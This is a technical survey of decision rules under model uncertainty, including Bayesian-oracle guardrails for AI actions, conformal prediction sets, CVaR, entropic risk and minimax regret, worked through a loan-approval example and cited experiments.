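Four years later Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, applied the idea to a *guardrail*, a check that runs before each of an AI system's actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of the probability of harm works if the correct member is in the majority, but otherwise the average can be far too low. The highest estimate is guaranteed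 not to be too low, because it can't be lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, and it is difficult to account for that without losing the guarantee.

Their simplest method is to multiply each theory's posterior probability $P(\tau)$ by its probability of harm $h_\tau$ and pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product. If the data are independent draws from one process, the true theory $\tau^*$ eventually has the highest posterior probability. From then on,

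$$P(\tau^*)\, h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau)\, h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; P(\tau^*)\, h_{\tau^*}$$

The left step holds because no theory is more probable than the true one, and the right step because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*)$ shows that the chosen theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability. This guarantee holds only eventually, and nobody can tell from the data from what point it applies.

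This method can also reject the safer of two actions. Suppose theories A to E have the same probabilities as the five loan models. Both actions are certain to cause harm under E, but under A to D the first has a 5% chance of harm and the second has a 15% chance. For the first action, E has the largest product, 0.03, so the estimate is 100%. For the second, A has the largest product, 0.045, so the estimate is 15%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 20% would block the first action and allow the second, even though the first is at least as safe under every theory.

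Bengio and colleagues' stronger method, which doesn't assume independent data, bounds harm by the highest estimate from any theory in a trimmed set. It ranks theories by probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for all theories ranked as high or higher. They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step.

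A 95% guarantee in the loan example therefore requires an $\alpha$ below 5% of 20%, or 1%. E has a probability of 3%, so it stays. Dropping E would take an $\alpha$ above 3%, which lowers the guarantee to less than 85%. The 95% guarantee is stricter than a 95% posterior set because it has to hold whichever model is true. If the bank does use E, unlucky evidence could still have cut E's probability to 3%, and the guarantee has to allow for that.

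The experiment in the paper is a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten known yes/no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and the agent learns about the list from the payouts. If a payout is above a threshold, which is about the average payout of the best machine, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable machines are therefore the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 plays, and Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

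When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, even at generous thresholds, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machines often exploded. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories' harm estimates, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. The method based on the largest product was about as restrictive as the one with a low $\alpha$. Even a guardrail given the hidden list had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per play, because 25 such plays have a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

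The researchers also measured how often the bound was above the true probability of harm. In theory, this frequency is guaranteed to be at least $1 - \alpha/P$, where $P$ is the prior probability of the true list. With 1,024 lists, this guarantee is empty for any $\alpha$ above about 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound was above the true probability much more often than guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions, where it made the guardrail too cautious. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the bound with a large $\alpha$ was usually too low, so the guardrail was not cautious enough.

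Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, just as $\mu_E$ does. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### When the true model is missing

All these guarantees require the true model to be on the list. An example in the appendix to the Bengio paper shows how badly the posterior can behave when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each extra tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses with 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the first theory has a probability of 99.98%. As the tosses continue, the probability keeps swinging between almost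 0 and almost 1.

A 95% set would therefore contain only the first theory at some times and only the second at others. A gambler using it would accept a bad bet on heads, then later a bad bet on tails. A gambler who guards against both theories refuses an even bet on either side. This also protects them against the fair coin, because a bet's expected result with a fair coin is halfway between its expected results under the two theories. In this example, dropping the less probable theory makes things worse, because the true probability of heads lies between the two theories' wrong values.

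If one theory on the list is closer to the truth than all the others, the posterior will concentrate on it as independent data accumulate. The harm bound then covers the harm that theory predicts, but real harm could be higher.

### Sets sized by past errors

*Conformal prediction* avoids the need for a true model by looking directly at how wrong a predictor has been. It produces a set of possible outcomes, not a set of models, and the decision maker then minimizes the worst loss over those outcomes. To get a set that misses the true outcome at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, one

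1. trains a predictor on some past cases;
2. takes $n$ other past cases and scores how far each outcome was from its prediction;
3. finds the score that ranks $(n+1)(1-\epsilon)$ from the bottom, rounded up;
4. keeps, for a new case, every outcome whose score would be no higher than that.

$$\Pr(\text{the true outcome is in the set}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If the new case comes from the same process as the $n$ past ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$, so the chance that it ranks above the cutoff is at most $\epsilon$.

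Suppose the loan applicant knows how much 19 past applicants would have needed to add, and has a formula that predicts the amount. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 1.5 and the formula predicts 3 for the applicant, the set runs from 1.5 to 4.5 and the worst-case rule leads to adding 4.5. The first section used the same region, but there the distance of 1.5 was the applicant's own guess. For 99% coverage, the cutoff would be the 20th smallest of 19 errors. No such error exists, so the set contains every possible amount, and the applicant would need at least 99 past cases to do better. (Some predictors have no usable error bound at all, and a later section describes a rule for them based on regret.)

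The guarantee holds even with a bad predictor, but the predictor's larger errors widen the set and make the worst-case decision more expensive. The guarantee is also only an average over cases. If one applicant in five is self-employed, a 90% set might cover 97% of the others and only 62% of the self-employed. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case. The guarantee also fails if the bank changes its policy, because the past errors then come from a different process.

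### Choosing the predictor and shaping the set

Several predictors can each give a valid 90% set and still lead to decisions with very different losses. In *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025) build each predictor's sets for past cases, find the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over each set, and record the loss that decision actually had. They then use the predictor with the lowest average loss.

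Using the same data to choose a predictor and to set the cutoff weakens the guarantee, because the chosen predictor may have done well on those cases by luck. With 400 past cases and ten predictors, a set meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time is guaranteed to do so only about 82% of the time. A slower version restores the full 90% guarantee. For each possible outcome of the new case, it assumes that outcome occurred and chooses the predictor again with the new case included. This works best when there are few possible outcomes.

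Bao and colleagues tested both versions on simulated decisions with five levels of disease and five treatments. The faster version missed the true outcome more often than the nominal 10% when there were few past cases or many predictors. The slower version kept its guarantee, with about the same average loss. Both had lower losses than picking a predictor at random, or using part of the data to choose one and the rest to set the cutoff. For every method, the actual loss exceeded the worst loss in the set in far fewer than 10% of cases, so the decisions were still more cautious than the 90% target required.

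The shape of the set also matters. Suppose a buyer needs one unit each of two goods, and when one price is higher than predicted, the other tends to be lower. A square set around the two predictions includes the case where both prices are high, so the buyer guards against a total that almost never occurs. A set that limits the total price avoids this problem of composite worst cases.

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns such a shape from the decision problem. It adjusts the flat sides of the set to lower the worst-case loss, then uses fresh data to set the size. In tests on simulated problems and a real dataset of heating and cooling needs in buildings, coverage was close to the 90% target, and the worst-case loss was the lowest or competitive with the lowest among the methods with valid coverage. Sets with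 the smallest area often did not have the lowest loss. Coverage could fall below 90% without the fresh data, or if too few cases were left for setting the size.

Each source of evidence can rule out some models. Suppose a credit bureau's data put the bank's threshold between 2 and 5, and a survey of past applicants puts it between 3 and 8. An applicant who trusts both can take the threshold to be between 3 and 5, and so needs to add only 5. If each range is right 95% of the time, both are right at least 90% of the time, so the smaller set has a weaker guarantee. If the two ranges didn't overlap, the set would be empty.

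Overlaps are much harder to compute when the sets contain probability distributions. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026) note that even deciding whether several such sets overlap can be NP-hard. Their approximation is at least as cautious as the exact overlap but less conservative than pooling the sources into one set. In a test with a classifier trained on noisy summary statistics, it roughly halved the shortfall from the best possible result, compared with using a single source's set.

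### The saving at equal coverage

The clearest measurement of how much a better set helps comes from *Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026). Zhang and Zhu study decisions where each case has its own hidden probability distribution. For example, two patients with identical records may respond differently to a drug, and each patient's outcome is observed only once. More data improves the estimate of the average distribution but doesn't identify the next patient's.

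Conformal prediction still gives some information about the next case's distribution. Suppose a region misses 2% of outcomes on average over all cases. Then at most 20% of cases can have distributions that put more than 10% of their probability outside the region, because otherwise the average would be above 2%. So with 80% confidence, the next case's distribution puts at most 10% outside, and the decision maker can ignore any distribution that puts more than that outside. Using several regions of different sizes rules out more distributions.

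The methods were tested on a problem of stocking two products, where a hidden event affects demand. The test measured each method's regret and how often its set contained the true distribution.

| Method | Regret | Set contains the true distribution | Promised cost holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distribution, no robustness | 0.848 | no set | 80% |
| Region around the average distribution | 0.853 | 35% | 85% |
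| Conformal set, one region | 1.616 | 93% | 100% |
| Conformal set, eight regions | 1.319 | 95% | 100% |

Going from one region to eight cut regret by 18% while coverage stayed about the same, but regret was still 56% higher than with no robustness. The set was also more cautious than intended, since the promised cost held every time and the target was only 80%. A decision maker who only wanted a cost estimate that holds 80% of the time could have used the average distribution, but Zhang and Zhu supplied that distribution exactly, and nobody would know it in practice.

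### Losses outside the set

Whatever the method, a decision maker who trims the set and then ignores what is outside it is betting that the excluded cases are not disastrous. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the best decision for someone who knows only that the true outcome is in the set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ and wants to minimize the worst expected loss. An opponent can put a probability of $1-\epsilon$ on the worst outcome inside the set and $\epsilon$ on the worst outcome outside it. If $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the losses in those two cases, the worst expected loss is

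$$L_{\text{in}} + \epsilon \,\max(L_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{in}},\; 0)$$

In the loan example, suppose the set contains the thresholds of A to D and $\epsilon$ is 5%. Adding 4 has a loss of 4 inside the set and 14 outside it, so its worst expected loss is 4.5, and it is still the best choice. If a refusal costs the applicant 200 instead of 10, adding 4 has a worst expected loss of 14, while adding 12 costs 12 whatever happens, so the applicant adds 12. Someone who looks only inside the set adds 4 in both cases. This rule takes account of the stakes without letting an improbable model alone determine the decision. But if the possible loss outside the set is unlimited, the penalty is infinite however small $\epsilon$ is, as it was for the simulated central bank.

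Wang and Dobriban tested the rule on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four actions. Doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia had a loss of 10 in one version and 100 in the other. In the first version, the rule had a slightly higher average loss than a method that looks only inside the set, but it made fewer of the worst mistakes. Trusting the classifier's probabilities had the lowest average loss but led to many more of the worst mistakes. In the second version, the losses of the method that looks only inside the set rose sharply as $\epsilon$ increased. The rule's losses stayed stable and were almost as low as those from trusting the probabilities, and it almost eliminated the worst mistakes.

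They found a similar pattern in a toy driving problem based on road images. On the same prediction sets, their rule had lower losses than the rule that looks only inside the set when $\epsilon$ was at least 3%. The proof that their decision is optimal assumes that the coverage guarantee holds for every kind of case, but the sets in both tests guarantee coverage only on average.

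## Giving bad models extra weight, but not all of it

Wang and Dobriban's rule limits how much weight an imagined opponent can put on cases outside the prediction set. The same idea works for an ensemble, without sorting the models into two groups. The decision maker starts with a weight $p_i$ on each model $i$, and the opponent may move weight towards the models with high losses. The result ranges from the average rule, if the opponent can't move any weight, to the worst-case rule, if the opponent can move all of it. The rules in between differ mainly in how they limit the opponent.

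### A cap on each model's weight

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Suppose the loan applicant gives the five models equal weights and looks at the worst 40%, the two models with the highest losses. Adding 4 has a loss of 14 under E and 4 under the others, so its CVaR is 9. Adding nothing has a loss of 10 under every model, so its CVaR is 10, and the applicant adds 4. Over the worst 20%, only one model counts, so CVaR equals the maximum loss and the applicant adds nothing.

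With $s$ for the fraction, the same number comes from a contest with an opponent who chooses new weights $q_i$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i L_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{s},\ \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}$$

The opponent can multiply any model's weight by at most $1/s$. It does best by raising the worst model's weight to its cap, then the next worst, until the weights add up to one. The result is the average over the worst fraction $s$. Shida and Ito (2025), in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove that the capped opponent and this average are equivalent for a finite list of scenarios.

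Over the worst 40%, the opponent can raise E's weight from 20% to 50%. Adding 4 is better than adding nothing unless E's weight is at least 60%, so the applicant switches when $s$ falls to one third and the cap reaches three times the starting weight.

CVaR is also easy to minimize, because it equals

$$\min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{s}\sum_i p_i \max(L_i - t,\, 0) \Big\}$$

This is the ceiling program, except that a model's loss may exceed $t$, with a penalty of $p_i/s$ for each unit of excess. If $s$ is no larger than the smallest weight, the penalty is at least 1 per unit for every model. Letting a loss exceed $t$ then adds at least as much to the objective as raising $t$ to cover it, so the program reduces to the worst-case rule.

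### An exponential average

Entropic risk has no cap. It uses a parameter $\theta > 0$:

$$\rho_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{\theta L_i}$$

The exponential stretches high losses much more than low ones. The decision maker averages the stretched losses, then takes the logarithm and divides by $\theta$ to return to the original units. Noorani and colleagues use this measure to choose recommendations for rejected applicants. A later section covers its test on real credit data.

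When $\theta$ is small, the exponential is close to the first terms of its series, $1 + \theta L + \theta^2 L^2/2$. Averaging these and taking the logarithm gives

$$\rho_\theta \approx \text{mean} + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\text{variance}$$

where both the mean and the variance are across the models. So as $\theta$ goes to 0, the average rule returns. (A similar variance penalty appears in work on training language models against several reward models.) Adding 4 has a mean loss of 6 and a variance of 16, so the approximation is $6 + 8\theta$. At $\theta = 0.1$ this is 6.8, and the exact figure is 6.95.

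When $\theta$ is large, the worst model's term dominates the sum. If that model has loss $L_{\max}$ and weight $p$, then

$$L_{\max} - \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{p} \;\le\; \rho_\theta \;\le\; L_{\max}$$

The left inequality holds because the sum is at least $p\,e^{\theta L_{\max}}$. As $\theta$ grows, both bounds converge to $L_{\max}$, provided the worst model starts with positive weight.

| Rule, with equal weights | Adding 3 | Adding 4 | Adding nothing | Choice |
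|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 6 | 10 | Add 4 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 10 | Add 4 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.2 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 10 | Add 4 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10 | Add nothing |
| CVaR, worst 60% | 9.7 | 7.3 | 10 | Add 4 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 13 | 9 | 10 | Add 4 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 13 | 14 | 10 | Add nothing |
| Maximum | 13 | 14 | 10 | Add nothing |

The entropic applicant switches from adding 4 to adding nothing at $\theta \approx 0.38$, where $0.8 + 0.2e^{10\theta} = e^{6\theta}$. The variance approximation puts the switch at 0.5, so it is already too optimistic about adding 4 at these values of $\theta$.

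The applicant's choice jumps because the loan losses change abruptly. With the two quadratic losses from earlier, where model 2 has a baseline of 0.5, the action moves smoothly from the equal-weight choice of 0.5 towards the worst-case choice of 0.75 as $\theta$ increases. It is 0.58 at $\theta = 1$ and 0.68 at $\theta = 5$.

Noorani and colleagues consider a case where the models' approval scores are spread evenly around the score from one reference model. If the spread is 0.2 either way, an applicant needs a safety margin of 0.2 in the reference score to be approved in the worst case. By their formula, the margin under entropic risk is 0.03 at $\theta = 5$ and 0.14 at $\theta = 50$. It approaches 0.2 slowly as $\theta$ grows because few models are close to the extreme.

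### Charging the opponent for moving weight

Entropic risk also comes from a contest with an opponent, who can now move as much weight as they like but has to pay for it. The price depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new weights $q$ from the starting weights $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

To get the divergence, we take the logarithm of each model's new weight divided by its old weight, then average these logarithms using the new weights. The divergence is zero if the weights haven't changed and positive otherwise. Moving all the weight to one of five equally weighted models gives $\log 5$, or 1.61. Moving it all to a model that started at one in a million gives 13.8, and giving any weight to a model that started at zero makes the divergence infinite. This is the relative entropy that Hansen and Sargent used, but here it compares two sets of weights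 on the models. If a bank picked its model at random with weights $q$, each observed pick would raise the log odds of $q$ against $p$ by $D(q\|p)$ on average.

To connect this with entropic risk, define tilted weights in which each model's share grows with its loss:

$$q^*_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\theta L_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\theta L_j}}$$

This is the same multiplication as in step 4 of the reweighting procedure. The sum at the bottom is $e^{\theta\rho_\theta}$, so $\log q^*_i = \log p_i + \theta L_i - \theta\rho_\theta$. Putting this into the divergence of any weights $q$ from $q^*$ and rearranging gives

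$$\rho_\theta = \sum_i q_i L_i - \frac{1}{\theta} D(q\|p) + \frac{1}{\theta} D(q\|q^*)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $q = q^*$. So the first two terms together never exceed $\rho_\theta$, and they reach it at the tilted weights:

$$\rho_\theta = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i L_i - \frac{1}{\theta} D(q\|p) \Big\}$$

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the general version, for any probability distribution, as a formula of Donsker and Varadhan from 1975.

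The opponent therefore incurs a penalty of $1/\theta$ for each unit of divergence. Suppose the applicant adds 4 and $\theta$ is 0.2. The opponent does best by raising E's weight from 20% to 65%. This raises the expected loss from 6 to 10.5, and subtracting the penalty of 2.4 leaves 8.1, as in the table. At $\theta = 0.38$ the penalty per unit is smaller, and the opponent raises E's weight to 92%.

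Minimizing entropic risk is thus a form of *distributionally robust optimization*, which means minimizing the worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions. Here the distributions are weights on the models. The more common form has a hard limit, under which the opponent can use any weights within a divergence of $r$ for free and none beyond it. In the loan example, raising E's weight to 60% takes a divergence of about 0.38, so that is the radius at which the applicant gives up. (The match with the value of $\theta$ is a coincidence.)

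*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) compares hard limits with divergence penalties for statisticians who doubt their model of the data. A hard limit guards equally against every distribution inside it, while a divergence penalty gives distributions less weight the further they are from the model. The paper also combines the two. In its example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts only the first. A hard limit that leaves the second team's data unrestricted treats it as equally plausible that the team fabricated everything and that it followed the protocol. The combined rule still assumes that the first team's data follow the model, but it penalizes departures from the model in the second team's data.

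The penalty replaces the single ceiling with a bound that rises as the true weights $q$ move away from $p$. Because $\rho_\theta$ is a maximum over all weights, the expected loss under any $q$ is at most $\rho_\theta + D(q\|p)/\theta$. For adding 4 at $\theta = 0.2$, the expected loss is at most 8.1 if the equal weights are right. If the bank certainly uses E, the bound is 16.2, which is above the actual loss of 14 and well above the minimax applicant's guaranteed maximum of 10.

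### Sure things, huge losses and units

The logarithm is an increasing function, so minimizing entropic risk is the same as minimizing $\sum_i p_i e^{\theta L_i}$, an ordinary average of an exaggerated loss. Entropic risk therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle for events that concern which model is right, and so avoids part of Sims's objection to the worst-case rule. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* credits Strzalecki (2011) with the stronger result that, among a broad family of penalized worst-case rules and under mild technical conditions, only the Kullback–Leibler penalty satisfies the principle. Hard sets, including the caps behind CVaR, satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence instead.

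When losses can be very large, entropic risk has the same weakness as the worst-case rule, because the exponential lets one very unlikely model determine the result. Suppose an action has a loss of 4 under every model except one, which has a weight of one in a million and a loss of 54. CVaR over the worst 20% is 4.00025, because the opponent can raise that model's weight only to five in a million. Entropic risk at $\theta = 0.38$ is 17.7. A model with weight $p$ begins to determine entropic risk once $\theta$ times its extra loss exceeds $\log(1/p)$. Neither measure helps if a loss is infinite, as it was for Cogley and Sargent's simulated central bank.

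The value of $\theta$ also depends on the units. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) notes that entropic risk is convex but not positively homogeneous, so doubling every loss does not necessarily double the risk. The applicant's 0.38 applies to losses in thousands of dollars, and in dollars it would be 0.00038. If the loan and all the thresholds were twice as large, the applicant would switch at 0.19, even though the problem is otherwise the same. A setting of $\theta$ from one problem therefore means little in another. CVaR doesn't have this problem because it is scale-invariant, according to Kuhn and colleagues.

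### Letting some models break a constraint

An applicant who requires approval from every model has to add 12. If the applicant instead allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the models to reject, they have to add 4 with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 3 with $\alpha = 0.4$.

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, proposed this for constraints learned from data. They give each model a yes/no variable that can switch its constraint off, and limit how many may be off. One test designs the cheapest food-aid baskets for Syria that meet a learned constraint on palatability. They trained 25 decision trees, each on a random half-sized sample of 1,000 baskets, and required a predicted palatability score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator generated the scores, so they could check the true palatability of each basket.

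Requiring all 25 trees to agree, instead of only half, raised true palatability by 11.3% and the cost by 2.5%. Predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, so the trees overestimated the gain. Full agreement added little to the cost here, probably because trees trained on samples of the same data tend to rate similar baskets highly. It would have been expensive if the ensemble had included a model like model E.

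A fractional constraint differs from trimming because the software chooses which models to ignore, and it ignores whichever ones make the action most expensive, however plausible they are. The constraint also doesn't measure how badly the action fails under those models, so a basket that one tree scores at 0.49 counts the same as one it scores at 0. A decision maker who cares about this can instead require the CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of models to stay within the limit. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the models can then break the limit, large violations count for more than small ones, and the problem stays convex if the losses are.

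### How much protection a little caution buys

A decision maker can try many values of $\theta$ or $s$ and plot the average loss of each resulting action against its exposure to wrong weights. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) proposes measuring this exposure by *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which the worst expected cost rises when the opponent is first allowed to change the weights slightly. If a smooth divergence such as Kullback–Leibler limits the opponent, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost.

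They plot this frontier for a shop that buys an item for 2, sells it for 10 and loses another 4 for each customer it turns away. Unsold stock is worthless. Demand is usually about 10 units, but one time in ten it averages 100. Ordering 24 units is best on average, with an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. A slightly robust order lowers sensitivity to 190, about 10% (the paper's text says 7.7%), and expected profit to 10.3, or 22%. With a much larger set, the shop orders 44 units, which lowers sensitivity only 4 points further, to 186, and expected profit to 3.3. This further loss of 7 in expected profit is more than twice the loss from the first 21-point reduction in sensitivity.

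The frontier is steep because of the problem itself. Gotoh and colleagues flatten it by adding an option, bought for an upfront fee, to return unsold items for 0.75 each. At an order of 44, the expected profit is still 3.3, but the sensitivity falls from 186 to 178. They set the fee equal to the expected refund and say that a real supplier would probably charge more.

In the same example, CVaR made the shop's bad outcomes worse. With weights capped at 1.45 times their starting values, which is CVaR over the worst 69%, the robust order was 18 units, fewer than the order that ignores uncertainty. When the cap is this tight, the opponent can only take weight from the best cases and spread it over all the others. In the loan example, CVaR over the worst 80% drops one of the best models and averages the other four. A decision maker who fears the bad tail should use a small fraction, and can blend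 CVaR with the average to keep the rule from becoming too cautious. Kuester and Wieland's blend of the average and the worst loss is the extreme version. With equal weights on the models, the loan applicant should add 4 under this blend as long as the worst loss has less than half the weight.

In other problems, the frontier can be almost flat at first. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017), Gotoh, Kim and Lim studied an investor choosing among ten assets with 50 months of data. A penalty parameter of 3, which plays the same role as $\theta$, cut the variance of the investor's results by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. In a classifier for breast-cancer data, a parameter of 0.2 improved the average fit by 1.1% and cut the variance by a third.

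They prove that, for smooth problems with concave rewards, a little robustness greatly reduces the variance while changing the mean much less. The average is flat near its best point, so a small step away from that point barely changes it. The same happens with the two quadratic losses. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average loss by 0.01 and lowers the worst loss by 0.09, while moving from 0.65 to 0.75 raises the average by 0.04 and lowers the worst by only 0.06. Their theorem covers only small robustness parameters, but in their experiments, as the parameter grew large, the benefits shrank and the harm to the mean grew. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan applicant, who can't take small steps.

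Other applications have similar frontiers:

- Shida and Ito varied the caution of a patrolling agent's route. The mean time to reach a location changed by up to 3%, and its standard deviation by up to 14%.
- *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) is about where to place assets that an adversary may threaten. Most of the gain in the worst case came at a cost of 2.1%, and doubling the size of the set raised the cost to 10.7%. Very small sets gave no extra protection at all.
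- Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bound the extra cost of a robust controller over one that knows the true distribution. It grows at most in proportion to the radius of the set while the radius is small, and at most with the square of the radius beyond that.

### Starting weights and a setting for the parameter

Unlike the minimax rule, every rule between the average and the maximum needs starting weights, so the problem with copies returns. With equal weights and the seven near-copies of E from the earlier example, the applicant would add nothing under any of these rules, even with $\theta$ close to 0.

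Posterior probabilities are a better starting point when there are data. The posterior used earlier gives E a probability of 3%. The applicant then adds 4 under entropic risk as long as $\theta$ is below about 0.88, and under CVaR as long as $s$ is above 5%. With the 95% set, the applicant stopped adding 4 once E's probability reached 5%. Under entropic risk, that threshold falls as $\theta$ rises, from 36% at $\theta = 0.2$ to 13% at 0.5 and just under 2% at 1. Under the average rule, it is 60%.

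Someone who fully trusts both the weights and the losses has no reason to move from the average. The extra weight on bad models is a hedge against wrong starting weights, so the parameter should reflect how wrong they might be. One way to judge that is Hansen and Sargent's test, which measures how easily data could be used to distinguish the worst case from the starting model.

A common alternative is to make the set large enough to contain the truth with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues object that these levels have nothing to do with the decision at hand, and in their portfolio example the levels fell at the conservative end of the mean-variance frontier. The usual method in machine learning is to pick the parameter with the best average result on resampled data, but in the same example this method picked zero, meaning no robustness. Gotoh and colleagues recommend considering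 the mean and variance together to choose a point on the frontier. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead tests whether the predicted worst-case cost holds up in a target share of data batches, and keeps doubling the largest radius it tries until one passes.

A decision maker can also set a target loss and choose the action that meets it at the highest $\theta$. For an applicant who will accept a loss of 9, that action is adding 4, which meets the target for $\theta$ up to 0.28. It may not be necessary to set $\theta$ exactly, because with equal weights every $\theta$ below 0.38 leads to the same advice.

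## Measuring regret instead of loss

The *regret* of an action under a model is its loss minus the smallest loss that any action could have had under the same model. An action has zero regret if it was the best choice for that model, however badly it turned out. Someone who follows Savage's rule, *minimax regret*, chooses the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest:

$$\min_x \max_i \Big\{ L_i(x) - \min_{x'} L_i(x') \Big\}$$

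In the loan example, the smallest possible loss is 2 under model A, 3 under B and C, and 4 under D. Under E it is 10, because the applicant can do no better than add nothing. Subtracting these figures from the losses gives the regrets:

| Amount added | Regret under A | B | C | D | E | Largest regret | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 | **10** |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
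| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | **4** | 14 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The applicant adds 4. The loss under E is 14, but 10 of this was unavoidable, so the regret is only the wasted 4. The result would be the same if E required a million dollars.

If the loan is worth $V$ instead of 10, an applicant who minimizes the largest regret adds nothing when $V$ is below 6, adds 4 when it is between 6 and 18, and adds 12 when it is above 18. The worst-case applicant never adds 4, whatever $V$ is. Minimax regret also needs no weights on the models, so adding near-copies of E doesn't change the decision.

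In the example with two quadratic losses, the regrets are $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$ for any constant $c$ added to model 2's loss. They are equal at $x = 0.5$, so the decision maker chooses 0.5 for every $c$, whereas the worst-case action depends on $c$.

In the euro-area study with $\lambda = 0$, the worst-case formula has a regret of 1.3 in the Area-Wide model, while the equal-weight formula's largest regret in any model is 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the figures are 1.8 and 0.6. Kuester and Wieland didn't choose either formula to minimize regret, so a formula chosen for that purpose might do even better.

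A single model can still determine the decision under minimax regret, but only if some choice gains a lot under that model. Suppose a sixth loan model matches D, except that the bank also pays a bonus of 25 to anyone who adds 12. Adding 4 then has a regret of 17 under the sixth model, so the applicant adds 12, however unlikely the bonus is. The new model would not change the worst-case applicant's decision. Dropping implausible models is therefore as useful for minimax regret as for minimax loss.

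### Noise and changing data

In machine learning, the unavoidable part of the loss is often noise, and the amount of noise can differ between the training data and the data the predictor is used on. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two possible data sources. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor must be a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

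Under the second source, a guess of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.29 and a guess of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.26. Most of each loss comes from noise, since even the ideal guess of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Under the first source, the losses are 0.04 and 0.25. Someone who minimizes the worst loss picks 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 under the second source but raises it by 0.21 under the first. Someone who minimizes the largest regret picks 0.3.

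Agarwal and Zhang also proved that a predictor can be trained for low regret with ordinary tools, using a game like the reweighting procedure described earlier. Suppose no case is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in training. With $n$ training examples and a bounded, well-behaved loss, the trained predictor's largest regret is within about $B/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest achievable. For squared loss and a convex set of predictors, the gap shrinks faster, like $B/n$. They also show that a predictor trained to minimize the worst loss can't in general approach the lowest achievable worst loss faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

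The difference between the two rules can grow with the size of the problem, as Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, proved for linear regression with several outputs. In their setting an adversary moves the data distribution by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ between training and use. The distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They compared four methods:

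- Ordinary least squares has no limit on its regret, even on problems that are otherwise easy.
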